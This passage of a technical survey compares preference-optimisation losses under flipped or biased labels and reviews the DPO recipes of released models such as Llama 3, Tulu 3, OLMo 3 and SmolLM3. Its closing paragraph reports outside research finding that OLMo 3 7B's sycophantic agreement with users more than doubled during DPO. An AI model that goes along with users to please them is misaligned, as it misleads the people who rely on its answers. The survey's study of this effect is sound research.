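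Flipped labels destroy information that rDPO can't recover, even with ε set correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with correct labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The estimate comes from an upper bound on the error of a simplified model, so the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

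### ROPO, Dr. DPO and symmetric losses

Other methods don't need an error rate. They reduce the weight of a pair when its label strongly contradicts the model's own ranking. Robust preference optimisation (ROPO) uses the weight

$$w_{\mathrm{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-m)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

where α controls how strongly it does this. With the usual α of 14, the weight peaks at 1 when the margin is close to zero and falls to 0.31 at a margin of −4. The loss with this gradient is a mixture of the DPO loss and σ(−m), with σ(−m) counting 14 times as much.

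Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, dropped the DPO part and used σ(−m) alone. This "sigmoid loss" is symmetric, which means that the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant, in this case 1. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average loss for a pair is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon$$

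Random flips therefore scale the loss down and add a constant, but don't change which model has the lowest loss. Nishimori and colleagues also tested a "ramp" loss. It is symmetric too, but it falls in a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere.

Distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to

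$$\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$$

which is larger when the model agrees with the label. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90% in one and 37% in the other. With the default β′ of 1, the factors are 1.42 and 0.58. With β′ = 0.1, they are almost exactly 2 and 0, so the second pair has practically no influence. Wu and colleagues describe this as guarding against the worst case. In fact, the formula favours the pairs that fit the model's current ranking best, which is the opposite of what worst-case training usually does.

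Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss are nearly the same method. At β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average σ(m), so minimising it over the whole data set is equivalent to minimising the average sigmoid loss. The table compares the weights that each loss gives to a pair. Only the proportions within each row matter.

| Loss | Model agrees with label (m = 4) | Undecided (m = 0) | Model contradicts label (m = −4) |
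|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Like KTO, the last two losses may ignore correct labels on difficult pairs. The sigmoid loss also discards the strength of a preference. Liang and colleagues proved that minimising it gives complete certainty to whichever response the majority prefers, even if the majority is 51%. They kept some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly to protect minority preferences.

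After each round of training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new responses to the discarded prompts. ROPO labels each new response as worse than both original responses, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss to the data. On Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had swapped labels, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO loss.

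### Mild losses below 30% noise, steep ones above 40%

Gao and colleagues used DPO to train T5-Large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH. They treated the judgments of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. They used it to label all the pairs, so they knew exactly how many labels were wrong, and to evaluate the results.

Below 30% noise, each ten-point increase in noise lowered the win rate over the SFT model by less than ten percentage points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse. A steep fall near 50% is expected because the labels contain no information at that level, so any remaining gain has to disappear. Liang and colleagues cite the 30-point loss as a reason to develop ROPO without mentioning that it applies only to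 very noisy data.

Besides random flips, the experiment included two more realistic kinds of error. In one, the labeller's choice was partly random but favoured the better response more strongly when the difference was large. In the other, the labeller relied on an inaccurate reward model. Both produce more errors when the two responses are close in quality. At the same noise rate, all three kinds of error did about the same harm, although mistakes on close pairs might seem less serious.

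The kind of error did affect which remedies worked. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward. At a suitable threshold, this removed over half the data and still improved the results for the two realistic kinds of error. It did not help with random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones. However, they measured the differences with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and real developers have no such model. Raising β or the dropout rate, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, did not reliably help with any kind of error and sometimes made the results worse.

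### What each method's inventors reported

**rDPO.** Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels swapped. They first removed pairs without a clear winner, so the remaining labels were reliable before the swap. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With the swapped labels, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with correct labels, while DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Positive tone is a single, simple feature, so label errors should average out unusually well here.

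On Anthropic HH, they flipped no labels and tried four values of ε for rDPO. The best was 0.1, which they also used for cDPO. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. rDPO's lead could mean that the data contain wrong labels, but they also tuned ε only for rDPO.

**ROPO.** Liang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on Reddit TL;DR and two instruction data sets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, giving six set-ups. They report that with 20% of the labels swapped, DPO lost 14.4 points, IPO 5.0 and ROPO 2.4 in each method's worst set-up. DPO lost between 1.5 and 6.2 points in the other five. Across all six, DPO lost an average of 6.0 points and IPO 3.2.

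DPO's loss of 14.4 points came from Llama 2 on Reddit summaries, where its win rate fell from 56.8% with unswapped labels to 42.4% with swapped ones. The amount of training accounts for much of this difference. After one epoch, the win rate was 49.0% with unswapped labels and 42.4% with swapped labels, a gap of about seven points. Further epochs raised the win rate of the model with unswapped labels to 56.8% but made the model with swapped labels worse.

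On the same task, ROPO's win rate barely changed, from 78.8% without swaps to 79.2% with 40% of the labels swapped. However, it was already 22 points ahead of DPO without swaps. Liang and colleagues take such leads as evidence of errors in the original data, but ROPO also trained on new responses that DPO did not receive, which may also explain the lead.

A test that added ROPO's parts one at a time, with Mistral on UltraFeedback, helps to separate their effects. With 40% of the labels swapped, DPO had a win rate of 82.7%. ROPO's loss alone raised it to 86.3%, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%. Adding new responses then lowered it to 87.7%. The loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Without swapped labels, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO.

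Wu and colleagues compared DPO with Dr. DPO by training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH with up to 40% of the preference labels swapped. Between no swapped labels and 40%, DPO's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2%, and Dr. DPO's fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO kept a lead of about three points but lost nearly as much accuracy as DPO. DPO's win rate also fell, from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the responses, so chance or bias in the judge probably accounts for part of the rise.

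### DPO loses only five points in a later comparison

Nishimori and colleagues compared six losses on 20,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. They started with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, applied supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and then trained it with each loss for one epoch. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' responses to 1,024 prompts with reference responses. They ran cDPO and rDPO with the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know.

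| Loss | Anthropic HH, no swaps | Anthropic HH, 20% | Anthropic HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no swaps | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss, no filtering | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
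| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

DPO lost only about five points on each data set when 40% of the labels were wrong. Neither cDPO nor rDPO beat it by more than 0.1 points at any flip rate. This is important evidence on cDPO and rDPO because it comes from researchers who developed neither method, but there is some doubt about the rDPO result. The paper's appendix gives the rDPO loss with a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus, which would make it a rescaled version of cDPO. The appendix also reverses cDPO's weights. Training with the reversed weights on unflipped labels would have taught the model to prefer the rejected responses. The scores rule this out, so both formulas may be misprints.

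The sigmoid loss beat DPO throughout. With 40% of the labels flipped, it led by 2.5 points on Anthropic HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but it already led by 1.3 and 3.0 points with none flipped. Its greater tolerance of the added errors therefore accounts for only about 1.2 and 2.2 points. The rest could come from errors already in the data, or from the shared settings (every loss used a β of 0.1 and the same learning rate) suiting the sigmoid loss better.

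The scores are averages over ten random seeds, but the seeds varied only how each trained model sampled its responses. Significance tests on the scores are therefore little help in judging how much they would change if the models were retrained. The results at a flip rate of zero provide an indirect check, because cDPO and rDPO are then identical to DPO. All three scored within 0.2 points of each other on both data sets.

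### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how much DPO's performance fell when 40% of the labels were swapped, and how far other loss functions outperformed it at that flip rate. The last column covers the loss functions that give less weight to contradictory pairs.

| Study and set-up | DPO's loss | cDPO against DPO | rDPO against DPO | Best similar loss against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Mistral, UltraFeedback | 7.9 | −23.8 | +0.6 | +3.7 (ROPO's loss alone) |
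| Liang and colleagues, Llama 2, Reddit TL;DR | 21.6 | +7.8 | +10.8 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, Pythia, Anthropic HH | 5.4 | −3.3 | +4.5 | +12.7 (Dr. DPO) |
| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama 3.2, Anthropic HH | 4.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.5 (sigmoid) |
| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama 3.2, UltraFeedback | 4.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +5.2 (sigmoid) |

The amount of training is one likely reason for the differences. DPO's performance fell most in a comparison where the model trained on unswapped labels benefited from several epochs, while Nishimori and colleagues trained for only one. They also trained small image networks for 100 epochs to judge which of two handwritten digits was larger. When 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the kind of loss DPO uses, and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The task is very different, but the result fits the idea that wrong labels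 do most harm when a network has time to memorise them.

The way a study measures success also matters. Gao and colleagues judged replies with the same reward model that supplied the correct labels, so their test would detect any failure to learn from those labels. In Nishimori and colleagues' test on Anthropic HH, the models beat the reference replies about 80% of the time, even with 40% of the labels swapped. But the starting model was already instruction-tuned, and the main results don't include its win rate. If it would have won most comparisons without preference training, there was little improvement for the wrong labels to undo.

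Errors already in the data are a less convincing explanation for DPO's small losses. Swapping 40% of the labels always cuts the difference between the shares of right and wrong labels to a fifth, for example from 50 percentage points to 10. A data set with many errors therefore loses the same proportion of its information as a clean one. Existing errors could still make the losses look smaller if they had already limited what DPO gained from the unswapped data.

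Differences in tuning affect the comparisons between methods more than they affect the overall trend. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, cDPO's win rate was 76.3% even without swapped labels, against 90.6% for DPO, which suggests that cDPO was run with an unsuitable setting. The 90.6% was the published score of Zephyr β, so DPO's 7.9-point drop in that set-up is a difference between models from two different teams.

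### Errors that follow a pattern

Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses can also handle one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Their proof covers errors that depend on the order of the two responses, because randomising the order makes those errors equally common in both directions. But an annotator who favours GPT-4 does so wherever its response appears. If the annotator always chooses GPT-4, the label is wrong in every pair where its response was worse, and a model trained with a symmetric loss would learn the bias. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on the content of the responses.

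Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested preference labels biased towards long responses and labels biased towards harmful ones. Their method, content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation (CNRPO), needs a small extra data set in which the bias is common. CNRPO first trains the model to show the bias whenever a special trigger phrase appears in the prompt. During the main training, it checks how the model would rank each pair of responses with the trigger present. If that ranking strongly agrees with the label, the bias alone could explain the label, so CNRPO gives the pair less weight.

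The length test used Llama 2 7B models trained on UltraFeedback data in which the preferred response was much longer in 30% or 50% of the pairs. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the SFT model's.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Average length | Win rate, 50% biased | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 35.5 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 43.3 | 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 | 29.4 | 361 |
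| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 | 58.3 | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9 | 363 | 46.2 | 352 |

rDPO had the highest win rate but also the longest responses, so it did not correct the bias. Its win rate may even have benefited from GPT-4's liking for long responses. CNRPO kept responses short, but its win rate was below 50%, which means that GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's responses more often. With only 150 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about four points.

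In the harmfulness test, 5% to 15% of the pairs had a harmful response labelled as the better one. At 5%, rDPO's responses were slightly less harmful than DPO's. At 15%, a reward model gave rDPO's responses an average harmfulness score of 3.96, compared with 3.67 for DPO, 3.57 for IPO, 3.28 for cDPO and 2.94 for CNRPO. CNRPO had the lowest score at every level, but it was the only method that received separate examples of the bias. A developer would have to know which bias to look for before collecting such examples.

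## What developers of released models chose and reported

Academic comparisons of preference losses usually involve small models, one data set and no further training. Developers of released models work with hundreds of thousands of varied preference pairs, models of up to 405 billion parameters, and other training stages before and after. Their technical reports are good evidence that a recipe works at scale, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because developers also choose methods for cost and convenience and seldom tune every option equally.

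Four reports document their recipes especially well: Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) from the research institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025).

| Model | Offline loss | β | Preference pairs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DPO with an SFT term | 0.1 | Newest human comparisons in each of six rounds | Another round |
| Tulu 3, 8B and 70B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 271,000 and 334,000 | Reinforcement learning |
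| SmolLM3, 3B | APO-Zero | 0.1 (best in tests) | 169,000 | Merging of checkpoints |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7B and 32B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 150,000 and 200,000 | Reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 260,000 | Reinforcement learning |

All of them kept the reference model. Their β values are not directly comparable, because length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. For two responses of 300 tokens, a β of 5 is equivalent to a β of 5/300, or about 0.017, in ordinary DPO. That is closer to the low values that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues than to the original default of 0.1.

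### How the teams compared losses

Meta made two changes to DPO to stabilise training. It left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the loss. The chosen and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so DPO pushes their probability up in one and down in the other. Meta suspects that this conflict made models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Meta also added an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that response's probability from falling. In academic tests, such a term prevented the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed, but it lowered chat scores more than any other change Zhao and colleagues tested.

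Meta also tried PPO for Llama 3 and reports, without giving figures, that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, especially at following instructions. Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed better on dialogue and programming, after putting far more effort into PPO. Llama 3's training was closer to online training than a single run of DPO is, because in each of the six rounds Meta collected new human comparisons of its recent models' responses and trained mainly on those. Meta's result is therefore weak evidence about DPO on one fixed set of pairs.

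Ai2 trained an early SFT version of Tulu 3 on UltraFeedback with four methods and averaged the scores over its benchmarks.

| Method | Runs | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model, so Ai2 adopted it. The choice fits the academic evidence that length normalisation helps, but Ai2 did not tune the methods equally. With the same β and learning rate, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4 after three epochs and 57.3 after one. Ai2 ran ordinary DPO only for three epochs, so ordinary DPO might have matched the length-normalised version after one. SimPO did poorly, unlike in most tuned comparisons of chat performance, but Ai2 tried it at only one learning rate.

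Ai2 chose DPO over PPO because it needed less compute. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. Ai2 trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledges that more tuning might have improved PPO. It also computed the reference model's probabilities in advance, as Meng and colleagues had suggested. This saved memory and left the training loss almost unchanged, which weakens one practical argument for dropping the reference model.

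Hugging Face chose APO-Zero for SmolLM3 after testing several losses on a set of instruction-following pairs. It reports in *The Smol Training Playbook* that APO-Zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points over the SFT model and had the best overall results on other kinds of task. In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, APO-Zero did clearly worse than DPO on Llama 8B but only slightly worse on Llama 3B, which is about SmolLM3's size. Hugging Face picked the loss before searching over learning rates and β, so another loss might have matched APO-Zero with better settings.

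In that search, a β of 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than it was before preference training. Hugging Face describes a lower β as keeping the model closer to the reference model, but a lower β usually lets it move further away. The models trained with a low β therefore probably moved too far.

### How much preference data helped

For Tulu 3, scores on several benchmarks rose as Ai2 added pairs with new prompts, which is why its final data sets are so large. But average performance stayed about the same when Ai2 added pairs without new prompts, expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the four responses to each prompt. Feng and Yang's much smaller experiment on sonnets had the same result.

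The benefit of so many prompts seems to conflict with the academic finding that a few thousand pairs are often enough. Variety may explain part of the difference, since Tulu 3's data cover instruction-following, general chat and many other kinds of request, while most academic tests used UltraFeedback alone. But Hugging Face tried between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs for SmolLM3 and found that performance was broadly stable, though it declined somewhat in reasoning mode beyond 100,000.

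The best number of preference pairs also depends on the skill. With OLMo 3, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. Ai2 trains for one epoch and uses the size of the data set to control how long training runs, so its results don't separate the effect of extra pairs from that of extra updates.

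Including responses from the model being trained also improved Tulu 3's results, in line with Pan and colleagues' experiment. Ai2's final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8B model and 3.3 points on the 70B model, perhaps because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70B model. The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained on labels from five different judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, had average scores within 0.7 points of each other.

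The best learning rate depended on the data, as Mahadik and colleagues also found in a later study. When trained on one data mix, Tulu 3 70B scored 1.6 points higher with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ than with 2 × 10⁻⁷, but on the final mix it scored 3.2 points lower with the higher rate.

### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

For their reasoning models, Ai2 and Hugging Face both used Qwen3 32B to generate the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B to generate the rejected ones. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, this method, the DeltaQwen rule, worked well with DPO but not with IPO or SimPO.

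Delta learning is the idea that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when imitating the better one would not help. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe a test on Tulu 3 8B, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K. SFT on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score to 70.3%, and SFT on responses from a 1-billion-parameter one lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on pairs with the 3-billion-parameter model's response marked as preferred over the 1-billion-parameter model's raised the original score to 81.5%.

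Ai2 found the same pattern with a development version of OLMo 3 Think 7B. SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, paired with responses from the smaller model, raised it to 72.9. Ai2 suggests that OLMo 3 had already learned from better examples than Qwen3 32B's, but this remains a conjecture, since Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same tests. In Pan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, SFT on the best responses came close to DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

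Ai2 also tried labels from a GPT judge for OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous version, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger models writing the responses | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
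| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 |

Stronger models brought no improvement until Ai2 made the rejected responses worse. Xiao and colleagues had likewise found that models learn little from pairs whose responses are similar in quality. Ai2 concludes that the judged pairs and the Qwen3 pairs complement each other, but much of the evidence comes from one benchmark. Adding the judged pairs to the Qwen3 pairs raised the BIG-Bench Hard score from 49.5 to 66.9. Without that benchmark, the average would have risen by one point instead of 2.8.

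Academic tests in 2026 give some reason for caution. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports gains of less than one percentage point, averaged over different pairs of models. It is also unclear what the model learns from the difference between paired responses. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), training on pairs of mathematics solutions helped even when both were wrong, and scores for the best and worst combinations of right and wrong answers differed by only 1.1 points.

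### Reinforcement learning now follows DPO

Offline preference training is still a common stage in 2026. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key methods in modern recipes. The reinforcement learning increasingly uses verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer rather than from a reward model. Ai2 trained Tulu 3 this way after DPO, on about 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts. For OLMo 3, Ai2 extended the method to programming and used a judge model to score general chat.

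Ai2 tested whether DPO was still worth running first. On a subset of benchmarks, OLMo 3 Think 7B averaged 70.1 after SFT, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three. DPO therefore added 2.2 points to a pipeline that already had reinforcement learning. The scores for the larger Instruct model, in its updated 3.1 version, show how the contributions differ:

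| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced all of the improvement in chat, and reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of it. Most of the improvement on competition mathematics came from reinforcement learning.

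Hugging Face released SmolLM3 without reinforcement learning, mostly for lack of time. When it later tried GRPO on mathematics problems, the model's AIME 2025 score in non-reasoning mode was nearly double its score with APO. The first attempt also made responses far longer, so Hugging Face had to add a length penalty.

The advantage of online training may come more from new responses than from the reinforcement learning algorithm. Hugging Face cites a test by Meta researchers in which Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.7% on a set of mathematics problems after offline DPO, 58.7% after DPO on constantly refreshed responses, and 58.1% after GRPO. Refreshing the responses only every 100 steps gave 58.9%.

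*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying ordinary DPO, with a β of 0.5 and no length normalisation, after SFT to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. At that β, a gap of 10 between the log-ratios reduces a pair's weight to below 0.01, so each pair soon has almost no influence on the model. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages. The first improved reasoning, safety and performance in several languages but slightly worsened coding and writing. The second prepared the model for reinforcement learning on research tasks. Each of its pairs isolates a single decision, such as whether to search for information before answering.

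Other developers leave out preference training. According to Hugging Face, the largest Qwen3 models go from SFT to reinforcement learning without DPO, while the smaller ones learn from the larger ones' outputs. Ai2 also notes that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference training.

### Why developers' results are hard to generalise

The number of releases that use a method overstates the evidence for it, because developers reuse their own and each other's work. Ai2 used length-normalised DPO with a β of 5 for both Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, and Hugging Face used Tulu 3's preference data for SmolLM3. Once a team has settled on a loss, it also selects data that work well with it, which makes later comparisons with other losses less fair.

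Few ablations measure how much results vary between training runs. When Ai2 repeated SFT on Tulu 3 70B with three random seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. On the 8B model, scores from five seeds stayed within 0.3 points. Ai2 then kept the best run at each size, which is sensible when building a model but slightly inflates its score. The comparison of OLMo 3 with and without DPO before reinforcement learning used one evaluation run per model.

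A model's scores after one training stage also do not always predict its performance after the next. Geng and Lambert describe an SFT model that scored lower than another but did much better after DPO. For OLMo 3, Ai2 limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter and its mathematics scores fell, but staff preferred the shorter answers in informal tests, and the 7B model trained this way performed better after reinforcement learning.

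Developers may not test for every side effect. Geng and Lambert mention models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Outside researchers found a more serious problem in OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with users to please them) more than doubled during DPO (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). The pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised the rate more than the judged pairs did, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning.
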